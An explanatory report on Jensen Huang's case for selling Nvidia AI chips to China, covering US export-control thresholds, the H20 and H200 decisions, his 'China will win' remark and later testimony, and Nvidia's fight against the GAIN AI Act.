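# Jensen Huang on selling AI chips to China: the "China will win" remark, the GAIN AI Act and the H200 approval

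## Nvidia's chips and the US limits on selling them to China, 2022 to October 2025

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, the American company that makes more advanced AI chips than any other. Through 2025 and 2026 he argued that the United States should let companies like his sell AI chips to China, a trade that US export rules have restricted since October 2022. During that time Nvidia fought a bill in Congress, the GAIN AI Act, that would have given American buyers first claim on such chips. In December 2025 President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25 per cent charge. The H200 was much more powerful than any chip Nvidia could then sell there.

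According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), supporters think chip sales could keep Chinese companies reliant on American technology. Opponents think the chips would fill a gap in China's own production and so strengthen a rival.

### What Nvidia sells

Huang founded Nvidia in 1993 with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem to make graphics chips for PC games. Drawing a picture on a screen takes a great many simple calculations at once, and so does running a neural network. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), the company moved its investment towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that taught itself to recognise what was in a photograph. By the quarter that ended on 26 October 2025, data centres accounted for $51.2 billion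 of Nvidia's $57.0 billion in revenue. (Huang resigned in November 2026 and returned to the job later that month.)

AI developers need the chips to train models and to run them. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, or parameters, over a huge body of data, and takes thousands of chips working together. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more chips the more people use it. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argues for keeping the controls, estimates that the computing power behind a leading training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. Only a few companies can manufacture such chips, and the fast memory they depend on is also scarce.

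Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips includes the H100, the H200 and the H20, a version that Nvidia weakened for the Chinese market. The newer Blackwell generation made up most of the company's data-centre revenue by October 2025.

### Export licences and the measure of a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can keep a list of controlled products and require a licence, or permission to send a given product to a given buyer or country, to export them. Applications to send advanced AI chips to China have faced a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse by default but can still approve a case on its merits.

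To decide which chips belong on the list, BIS relies mainly on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and they make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each one as two operations. In practice, an exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length of the input numbers. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. If it has several processing units, the exporter adds up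 their results.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 296 by the bit length, 8, gives 2,368. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (148 × 16 = 2,368) because the chip performs half as many operations per second on numbers twice as long.

Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. BIS counts only dense calculations, which don't use the shortcut. The dense figure is half as large, at 1,979 trillion, and the research firm SemiAnalysis also lists it in *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives the H200 a score of 15,832, which is 6.7 times the H20's.

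The table compares these two chips with three others. The Blackwell figures are from *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note by the bank MUFG, and the H100 figures are from SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications*. The B30A is a Blackwell chip that Nvidia designed for China but had no permission to sell there.

| Chip | Generation | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
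|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | Hopper | 15,832 | 3.35 |
| H200 | Hopper | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B30A | Blackwell | about 30,000 | 4.0 |
| B300 | Blackwell | about 60,000 | 8.0 |

The main thing TPP leaves out is memory bandwidth, shown in the last column, which is the rate at which a chip moves data between its memory and its processing units. When a language model writes a reply, the chip reads the model's parameters from memory roughly once for each word, and the processing units can spend much of their time waiting for data. The H100 and the H200 have identical TPP, but in Nvidia's own comparison the H200 ran Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 1.9 times as fast. The gain came partly from the H200's faster memory and partly from its larger memory, which let it handle 32 requests at once, compared with eight for the H100.

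The H20 shows that a TPP limit restricts training much more than inference. Before the chip reached mass production, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* put it more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running language models, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high. Its memory bandwidth is about 19 per cent higher than the H100's, which probably accounts for most of the lead. The H20 is far weaker at training, which depends more on raw calculation.

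TPP also does not measure how fast chips pass data to one another, which matters when thousands of them work on one model. Nvidia did not reduce this speed in the H20, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, the same as the H200's. TPP is also a theoretical peak, which a chip may not reach in use. The Ascend 910C, the best AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei in 2025, comes close to the H100's theoretical performance, but McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek who found that it delivered about 60 per cent of the H100's performance.

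### The controls, from 2022 to the Diffusion Rule

BIS announced the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. It said it wanted to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on advanced chips could help to design weapons. The rule covered Nvidia's H100 and its A100, a chip from 2020. As CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* explains, the rule combined a limit on processing power with a limit on the speed of the links between chips, on the theory that a buyer needed both powerful chips and fast links to build a large AI system.

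A chip needed a licence only if it exceeded both limits. Nvidia therefore sold China the A800 and the H800, whose link speed it had cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, below the threshold. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the bureau's test no longer included link speed, the parameter Nvidia had designed its Chinese chips around. The bureau replaced it with performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a test like this, a company could split one large processor into several small ones, each under the limit, and let the buyer join them up again. The new rule covered the A800, the H800 and even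 the RTX 4090, a gaming card. It also covered Chinese companies' purchases through offices in other countries.

For a data-centre chip on its way to China, the thresholds come to this:

- with a TPP of 4,800 or more, it needs a licence whatever its density;
- with a TPP of 2,400 or more, it needs one if its density is at least 1.6;
- with a TPP of 1,600 or more, it needs one if its density is at least 3.2.

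Nvidia answered with the H20 and two lesser chips, the L20 and L2. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just over 1 per cent below the 2,400 threshold. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives its density as 2.9, just under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia very probably designed the chip to stay below both. The H20 was legal to sell to China and became Nvidia's main AI chip there.

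In December 2024, BIS restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The restriction covered memory sold by itself but exempted memory already packaged with a processor. Nvidia could therefore still sell China the H20, which contained memory that Chinese chipmakers could no longer buy separately.

In its last days the Biden administration tried something much wider. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have extended licensing for advanced chips to most of the world and sorted countries into three tiers:

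- The United States and 18 partner countries needed no licence.
- Most other countries faced a cap on the total computing power that each company could bring in, with an easier path for data centres that BIS had approved beforehand.
- China, Russia and North Korea stayed under the presumption of denial.

Direct sales to China already needed licences, so the rule affected China through its limits on middle-tier countries. BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting chips, or renting time on them, through third countries. The rule also threatened Nvidia's sales nearly everywhere else. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, which argues against such controls, notes that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. They never had to, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the rule. It promised a replacement, but in November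 2025 Nvidia was still telling investors that the scope and timing were uncertain.

### The H20 stop and the 15 per cent arrangement

By then, the new administration had tightened the rules on China itself. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence, along with any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The government left the existing thresholds unchanged but added these two qualities, which TPP does not measure and which made a chip with a low TPP score useful.

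Nvidia (2025) told investors in May that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for stock it no longer expected to sell and supplies it had promised to buy.

Four months later, in August 2025, the government reversed course and granted licences for some H20 sales to certain Chinese customers. It also approved a comparable chip, the MI308, from Nvidia's competitor AMD. In return, it was to receive 15 per cent of the revenue from these sales.

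The legal basis for that share was weak. In its filing for the quarter to 26 October 2025, Nvidia wrote that officials had "expressed an expectation" of 15 per cent or more, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. The company warned that such a regulation could expose it to lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible obstacles: the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences.

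The H20 brought in little revenue from China in any case. Nvidia made no H20 sales there in the quarter to July, Fortune (2025) reported, and it left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter, though it estimated that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth if "geopolitical" issues cleared up. The issues persisted, and by the time of its November filing Nvidia had taken in about $50 million under the August licences. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitical tensions and growing competition for the missing orders, according to TrendForce. Chinese authorities had meanwhile been urging companies to avoid the H20.

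### Nvidia in China by October 2025

In May 2025, Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50 per cent, down from 95 per cent four years earlier, as quoted in Red Hot Cyber's *Nvidia loses 95% of the Chinese AI market* (2025). On 6 October, at an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities, he said the share had gone from 95 per cent to zero. He blamed US export controls and called the policy a "mistake", according to Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia's China Market, CEO Says* (2025).

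Nvidia reports revenue by the country where a customer has its headquarters, but its accounts contain no market-share figure to compare with Huang's. Companies based in China, including Hong Kong, accounted for $2.97 billion of revenue in the quarter to 26 October 2025, down from $8.14 billion a year earlier. Their share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 23 per cent to 5 per cent.

Sales of nearly $3 billion in a quarter do not contradict Huang, who was talking about AI chips. The figure covers everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards, and counts what Chinese companies buy for use abroad. The filing supports him fairly well on AI chips, since it calls H20 sales in the quarter "insignificant". In August, Nvidia had warned that it "would effectively be foreclosed" from China's data-centre market if it could not make a competitive product that Washington would approve (quoted in Fortune,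 2025). By November, the company wrote that this had happened.

The filing fits less well with the cause Huang named. US controls had blocked sales of Nvidia's better chips to China, and the April stop had ended sales of the H20. But from August the company held licences it could barely use, and in November it said its problem was that it lacked a competitive product both governments would accept. Huang said at the Citadel event that he hoped for a change. Until then, he said in remarks quoted in Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*, "In all of our forecasts, we assume zero for China."

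## Huang's own words: who is winning the AI race, in public and under oath

Huang made his best-known comment about China a month after the Citadel event. On 5 November 2025, he told the Financial Times, "China is going to win the AI race." He was speaking on the sidelines of the newspaper's Future of AI Summit in London.

### The forecast and the softer statement

His reasons were electricity and regulation. According to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"*, he said Beijing was subsidising power for companies that ran Chinese alternatives to Nvidia's chips, while American states were considering AI rules that could result in "50 new regulations". Slashdot's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Says China 'Will Win' AI Race With US* quotes him as saying that "Power is free" in China and that "cynicism" was holding back the West, including Britain. *Is China about to win the AI race?*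 (Nolan, 2025) also lists export restrictions among Huang's reasons. A week before Huang's remarks, Trump had met Xi Jinping without lifting the ban on Nvidia's most advanced chips.

Hours later Nvidia posted a statement from Huang. "As I have long said, China is nanoseconds behind America in AI," he said, and he called it "vital that America wins by racing ahead and winning developers worldwide". Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks after saying 'China is going to win'* treats this as a retreat, but notes that he had used the nanoseconds line many times.

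The statement replaced Huang's forecast that China would win with a claim about the present gap and a wish that America win. Huang did not deny the quotation, and the two positions are compatible, since a country that is slightly behind can still win. The remedy changed more. Someone who thinks China will win because its power is cheap and its rules are light would want changes to American energy policy and state law. The statement instead called for "winning developers worldwide," which is Nvidia's argument for selling chips abroad, including to China.

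Huang's account of the gap had varied more than his phrase "as I have long said" suggests. In April 2025 he said China was "right behind" the United States in what he called an "infinite race". At an Nvidia conference in Washington the week before the London summit, he said "we are well ahead today".

On 3 December 2025, John Hamre, who runs the Washington think tank CSIS, asked Huang about the remark. "It was a very good headline," Huang replied, according to the transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He complained that it had left out "the disclaimer part", then gave a longer answer that divided AI into five layers.

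| Layer | Who Huang put ahead | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | China | It has twice as much as the United States, and its supply is growing while America's is flat |
| Chips | United States | It is "generations ahead", though he warned against complacency |
| Infrastructure | China | An American data centre takes about three years to build, and China builds much faster |
| Models | Split | The best US models are about six months ahead, but China is "way ahead" on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt |
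| Applications | Undecided | He guessed that 80 per cent of Chinese people expect AI to do more good than harm, and that Americans split the other way |

This view is much more cautious than the headline. Huang did not say how the five layers combine to determine a winner, but he gave the most weight to applications. He said the country that uses the technology first and most wins the industrial revolution that comes with it.

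### How the forecast has held up

Huang gave no source for his six-month estimate, but it has held up better than "nanoseconds". In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models still came from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were Chinese and some months behind. So China had not overtaken the United States a year after the remark. That does not prove Huang wrong, because he set no date and never said what winning would mean.

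A lead of a few months can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it said had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and browser. It held the model back from the public so that software makers could patch the flaws first. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, American software makers would not have had that time.

Huang was about right about the amount of energy, since China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. But "power is free" was an exaggeration, judging by his later remarks at CSIS. When Hamre said there that China halves energy costs for chip companies, Huang agreed and guessed that American companies pay four to eight times as much for energy as Chinese ones. That is a large advantage, but an AI developer can use the power only if it has chips to run.

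### The case for selling

Huang's argument for selling chips to China would stand whichever country was ahead. It has four steps:

1. Developers write software for the chips they can get, and moving it to other chips later is slow and expensive. Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a programming platform that the company introduced in 2006 and has built up since.
2. China has a very large share of the world's AI developers, and they publish many of the leading open-source models. If they work on Nvidia's chips, their models will run best on American hardware wherever people use them.
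3. A ban does not stop these developers. It gives Huawei a huge home market without its strongest competitor, and with it the scale to improve.
4. Huawei then exports its chips together with Chinese models tuned to them, and American companies lose customers in India, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia as well.

His precedent for the third and fourth steps is 5G, the mobile network technology. He said at CSIS that Western governments thought they had isolated Huawei in China, but that it had a billion phone users to itself there, grew by serving them, and then exported its equipment to the Belt and Road countries, where Beijing finances infrastructure. He thinks the same has begun in chips. He says China's semiconductor industry is doubling every year, while the industry elsewhere grows by 20 to 30 per cent. If those rates lasted, an industry a tenth the size of its rival would catch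 up in about five years. He gave no figures to support the doubling, and few industries double five years in a row.

The second step depends on how many AI researchers are in China, and Huang's statements about this differ. In August 2025 he said that about half of the world's AI researchers "are in China", but at CSIS he said that half of them "are Chinese". The argument needs the first claim, because the second also counts Chinese researchers at laboratories in California, and an export ban will not make them switch to Huawei's chips.

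He has made much the same case to different audiences. In a July 2025 interview on Chinese state television, translated by Geopolitechs (2025), he said China's AI would keep advancing even without Nvidia. By May 2026 he was warning that China had "all the chips they need", according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent'* quotes him as saying the US policy "largely backfired", though he allowed that it may have made sense at the time.

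### Does China lack computing power?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent more than half an hour on China when he interviewed Huang in April 2026. Patel said he had not made up his mind about chip sales and was playing devil's advocate.

Patel's main objection was that China is short of computing power. US-led controls keep Chinese chipmakers from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so they are stuck at what the industry calls 7 nanometres while Nvidia moves on to 3 and below. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has. He also said that leaders at DeepSeek and at Qwen, another Chinese model developer, name computing power as their bottleneck. With more chips, they could train better models sooner. They could also run many more copies of them, which would increase the danger from automated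 hacking by allowing a million hackers to run instead of a thousand.

Huang replied that China already had enough computing. He said Mythos had needed only a "fairly mundane" amount, and Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, because they had spare electricity. He equated 7-nanometre chips with Nvidia's Hopper generation, on which developers had trained most current models. He also said that better algorithms had contributed more to AI than better hardware, and that China had the researchers to find them. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang answered, "A ton. Millions."

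Connecting more chips does work, but it takes many more of them. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that White House officials had found Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system as good as Nvidia's NVL72. He objected that Huawei was linking ever more of its less capable chips (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). The Huawei system uses 384 chips, more than five times as many as Nvidia's 72. A country with plenty of electricity can run the extra chips, but it still has to make them. Moolenaar, who wants tighter controls, also cited evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). If he is right, Huawei's sales so far are weak evidence of what China can manufacture by itself.

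Huang undercut his own case later in the interview when he said the United States has "100x more" computing power than anywhere else. That would put China much further behind than Patel's estimate did. A country with a hundredth of America's computing power could still have enough for a dangerous model, which is what Huang meant when he said China was already past the threshold. Patel answered that no such threshold exists, because every additional chip helps.

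Patel also asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips so badly if they could do just as well without them. "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have," Huang said. This explains why Huawei's sales rise when Nvidia leaves, but Huang was also conceding that the buyers would be better off with Nvidia. He first attributed the advantage to easier programming, then stopped disputing the point: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefit to American industry was worth it. He and Patel now agreed that the sales had a downside but disagreed about how much weight to give it.

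### Would sales keep China dependent?

Patel pointed out that Tesla sold good electric cars in China for years and Apple sold good phones, yet Chinese companies now dominate both markets. Huang replied that programmers can't switch computing platforms overnight the way drivers can switch car brands. He gave the example of x86, the design behind most PC processors, which has stayed dominant for decades because so much software depends on it.

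This reply is weak because the biggest AI developers do switch. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPUs. Huang said only that this takes "a lot of work". He is probably right that a small company in Jakarta will use whatever a model runs on without extra work. But leading Chinese laboratories, the ones that worry supporters of the controls, can pay engineers to do the work. They are therefore likely to be the least dependent, although Washington would most like them to be dependent.

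Selling chips to China also requires a willing buyer. Chinese authorities had been steering companies away from the H20 since the summer of 2025, and at CSIS Huang joked that Nvidia was the first company in history to be "banned on both sides". A government that fears dependence on American chips can limit how many its companies buy, and use the ones it allows until Huawei catches up.

### The seller's interest, and Amodei's comparison

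Huang has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, so his advice would make Nvidia a great deal of money. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, describes him as "doubtless talking his agenda and book" and as an unreliable narrator. Huang is open about this interest. He told Patel that Nvidia is an American company, so its sales are part of America's lead. He then made a similar accusation, asking why the chip industry should lose an entire market for the benefit of "one company", evidently meaning Anthropic.

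He has a point, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports export controls and his company competes with Chinese developers who would like more chips. Huang's own interest is a good reason to discount claims that only Nvidia is in a position to make, such as how much computing power Huawei has shipped, but neither man's interest makes his argument wrong.

Patel quoted Amodei's argument that selling AI chips to China is like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The point is that American parts do not make a weapon any safer for Americans. Huang called the comparison "lunacy". When Patel compared the chips to enriched uranium instead, Huang called that a "lousy analogy" because China can make its own chips and people use chips for many ordinary purposes.

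Those objections to the analogy are fair, but they don't refute the point behind it. Patel asked how building on American technology would stop a Chinese developer with a Mythos-level model from attacking American software. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang said. He proposed that American and Chinese researchers agree on what not to use AI for. Governments could pursue such an agreement with or without chip sales. When Patel asked him to acknowledge that sales had a potential downside, Huang instead described the potential downside of not selling.

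### Under oath

Huang next had to answer such questions under oath. He had been briefly absent from his job in November 2026 after reports of personal misconduct, including a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based buyer of Nvidia chips. US officials reportedly suspected the former executive of ties to Chinese intelligence. On 1 December, members of two House committees questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

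The committees' Republican chairmen, Brian Mast and Moolenaar, released the transcript three days later, each with his own selection of highlights. In the most important entry on China, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) summarizes Huang as testifying, on page 238, that selling Blackwell chips to China would be good for America. The H200 approval of December 2025 had excluded Blackwells, so he was still asking for more than Washington had granted. The committee also lists him as saying he did not know whether Nvidia was helping China train models on Blackwells.

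Both lists are partisan selections, and the chairmen released them with a call for Congress to pass export control legislation before the end of the year. Mast's committee opens its list by counting how often Huang said "I do not recall" (138 times) and "I don't know" (122). The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights an answer missing from Mast's list, in which Huang accepted the need for strong licensing rules on advanced chips. It also includes his statement that he would sell to a company involved in genocide if the law allowed it, which the committee took as proof that he had no concern for human rights.

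On 3 December he testified in public before the Senate Banking Committee. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony, set out three principles:

- The world's AI infrastructure should use American technology.
- America should always get the most advanced chips first, and have more of them than any other country.
- Open models are important to America's freedom to innovate.

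The first principle states the dependence argument in one sentence and does not mention selling to China. The second resembles the aim of the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia had fought a year earlier. It would also allow Blackwell sales, as long as Americans get priority access to Vera Rubin, the next generation. Huang wrote that America "must win" the AI competition and did not predict that China would. He also conceded that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in geopolitics.

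In her opening statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his chip sales to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

### What he said about smuggling

Huang's position changed most on diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers barred from having them. In 2025, when he was not under oath, he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

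By the committee's own account of the House interview, Huang said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them, but would not say whether he stood by his earlier remark. The committee's announcement went further, saying he had "finally" admitted that diversion exists. Huang plainly admitted it two days later, when the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, questioned him. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said. He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who build them into complete machines, and that the supply chain is "very complicated", PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported.

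The change affects his wider argument because, if smugglers are supplying China, some of the computing power he cites as proof that the controls have failed may come from Nvidia's own chips.

He acknowledged that smuggling happens but did not acknowledge any particular case. In carefully worded written testimony, he said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer "it believed" was diverting them. This statement concerns what Nvidia knew, so it could be true even if a great many chips reached China.

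Senators pressed Huang hardest on Megaspeed. Senator Chris Van Hollen, citing Bloomberg, said that it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Huang answered that Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres, compared the chips there with its shipping records and found nothing to support the claims, according to Decoding Fox News's edited transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking* (2026). Such a count can show whether chips have left a building, but not who is using them over the internet, and Scott had opened the hearing with reports that Chinese developers were using chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The count also left open the question of Megaspeed's affiliates, some of which Huang said Nvidia was only learning about from the press. He said that Nvidia had no conclusions yet on whether Blackwell chips had reached China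 and would work with law enforcement.

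## The bill and the lobbying record: Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers legal priority over buyers in China for AI chips. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed it in September 2025 as an amendment to the defence bill. Congress passes this bill every year, so a measure attached to it has a much better chance of becoming law than a standalone bill. Nvidia campaigned against the act until negotiators dropped it that December.

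### From the September draft to the Senate vote

The draft that Banks and Warren submitted on 2 September, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), began with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. It called on the Commerce Department to deny export licences for the most powerful AI chips, including any with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H200's score is more than three times that. The binding part made such sales to China depend on American demand rather than forbidding them. It also extended the licence requirement to every country outside three lists of mostly allies and partners.

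Two days later Roger Wicker, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed adding a requirement to the defence bill that American buyers come first, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The Senate passed the bill on 9 October with a GAIN AI Act built around a right of first refusal, which would let American customers buy chips that a company was about to sell to China. Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the result is a poor measure of support for GAIN alone. The House had passed its own defence bill on 10 September, by 231 votes to 196, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. That bill had no equivalent provision, leaving negotiators from the two chambers to settle the matter.

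Some press accounts overstated the act's power. Cointelegraph's *US Senate passes GAIN Act prioritizing domestic AI and HPC chip sales* reported that it gave Congress the right to deny licences for the most advanced chips. Even the September draft contained only an opinion on denying those licences, and it left licensing to the Commerce Department.

On 6 November Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the act as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It left out the sense of Congress and required licences only for sales to countries of concern. A week earlier, John Moolenaar and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi had introduced a House version with nearly the same conditions.

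### What an exporter had to certify

The November Senate bill covered every chip that met one of the existing TPP thresholds. It also covered any chip with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which included the H20 (4,000 gigabytes per second) despite its low TPP. The bill exempted gaming cards and other chips not designed or marketed for data centres.

The countries of concern were mainly those under a US arms embargo, and they included China, Hong Kong and Macau. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) puts the total at about two dozen. The bill also covered buyers whose parent company had its headquarters in one of these countries, so a Chinese company could not avoid the rule by buying through a foreign subsidiary.

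To get a licence, the exporter had to certify that:

- it had offered the chips by public notice, given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for them, and put first any American buyer who then took real steps to complete the purchase within another 15 business days;
- it had no backlog of American orders for the same chip, or for a comparable one that relied on much the same production process, infrastructure or supply;
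- it could not reasonably foresee the sale causing such a backlog, or reducing critical production capacity for Americans, in the next 12 months;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS had to deny the licence if an exporter could not certify all of this, and was still free to deny it if the exporter could.

The bill defined a backlog as a documented American order that the company had not filled, or would not be able to fill, within a normal delivery time. It set no minimum order size, so one small late order was enough to create a backlog.

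Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 10,000 data-centre chips to a cloud company in Shanghai, and chips of this kind normally take six months to deliver. It posts a notice, and an American start-up asks for 3,000 of them and pays a deposit in time. The start-up gets its 3,000, which leaves 7,000 for Shanghai. Whether the chipmaker can export those depends on its other American orders. Say a university in Ohio had already ordered 500 chips:

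| What the university ordered | When the chips will arrive | What happens to the 7,000 for Shanghai |
|---|---|---|
| The same chip | Month five | The chipmaker can certify, and BIS may license the sale |
| The same chip | Month nine | BIS must refuse all 7,000. The chipmaker can fill the university's order from this stock and apply again to export 6,500 |
| A newer chip that shares the older one's production lines | Month nine | BIS must probably refuse all 7,000, and the chipmaker can't fix the problem with the older chips it has in stock |
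| A newer chip with a separate supply chain | Month nine | The late order does not block the sale |

The third row would have mattered most to Nvidia. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes the Hopper and Blackwell generations on closely related processes. BIS would have had to decide whether that made an H20 "comparable" to a Blackwell chip. If BIS decided it did, one late Blackwell order in the United States could have held up every H20 bound for China.

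### Were American buyers going without?

The bill's supporters argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so each one it exported to China was one that an American user did not get. The September draft described demand as far above supply, with Americans waiting "many months, if not longer". Warren said after the vote that small businesses and start-ups should not have to queue behind "China's tech giants", according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said customers had booked up Nvidia's Blackwell line about 12 months ahead in late 2024.

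Nvidia replied that it would "never deprive American customers" to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist. It likened the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called a policy based on "doomer science fiction", meaning exaggerated fears of AI catastrophe. In September 2025 it said it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay, and that selling the H20 did not reduce its supply of anything else. The White House had taken a similar view of supply in July, when Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, according to CSIS.

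Nvidia was probably right about the H20. The April 2025 stop on sales to China left the company with chips it no longer expected to sell. If American demand for the H20 had been strong, Nvidia could have sold the stock in the US. Few American buyers would have used a right of first refusal on the chip.

The Blackwell queue is better evidence of scarcity, but it did not include Chinese buyers because Nvidia was not allowed to sell them Blackwells. Sales to China could only have lengthened the queue indirectly, by using up factory time, memory or packaging that Nvidia could have put into Blackwells. Nvidia denied that this was happening, and outsiders could not check because its order book and production plans are private.

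Nvidia's statements to investors were harder to reconcile with a market in which no customers were waiting. On 19 November 2025, Huang announced that Blackwell sales were "off the charts" and that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip Nvidia makes). When similar reports spread in September, Nvidia explained that cloud companies had rented out all the chips they owned, which did not mean that Nvidia was unable to fill new orders. That distinction is fair, but the bill required an exporter's forecast of its backlog to take account of what it told investors, and a company reporting demand this strong would have struggled to rule out a backlog for 12 months. The certification would also have turned Nvidia's assurance into a formal statement to the government, with penalties for misrepresentation.

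### The companies that backed it

Several of Nvidia's large customers supported the bill. Microsoft did so publicly, Amazon's cloud division told Senate staff privately that it was in favour, and Anthropic also backed it. Google and Meta took no public position.

Statements by Microsoft and Amazon executives gave the scarcity argument little support. On 29 October 2025, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors the company had not really been short of chips in recent years. "We were short the space or the power," she said, in remarks quoted by Brookings. A day later, Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said power was perhaps his company's bottleneck, though at some point it might be chips.

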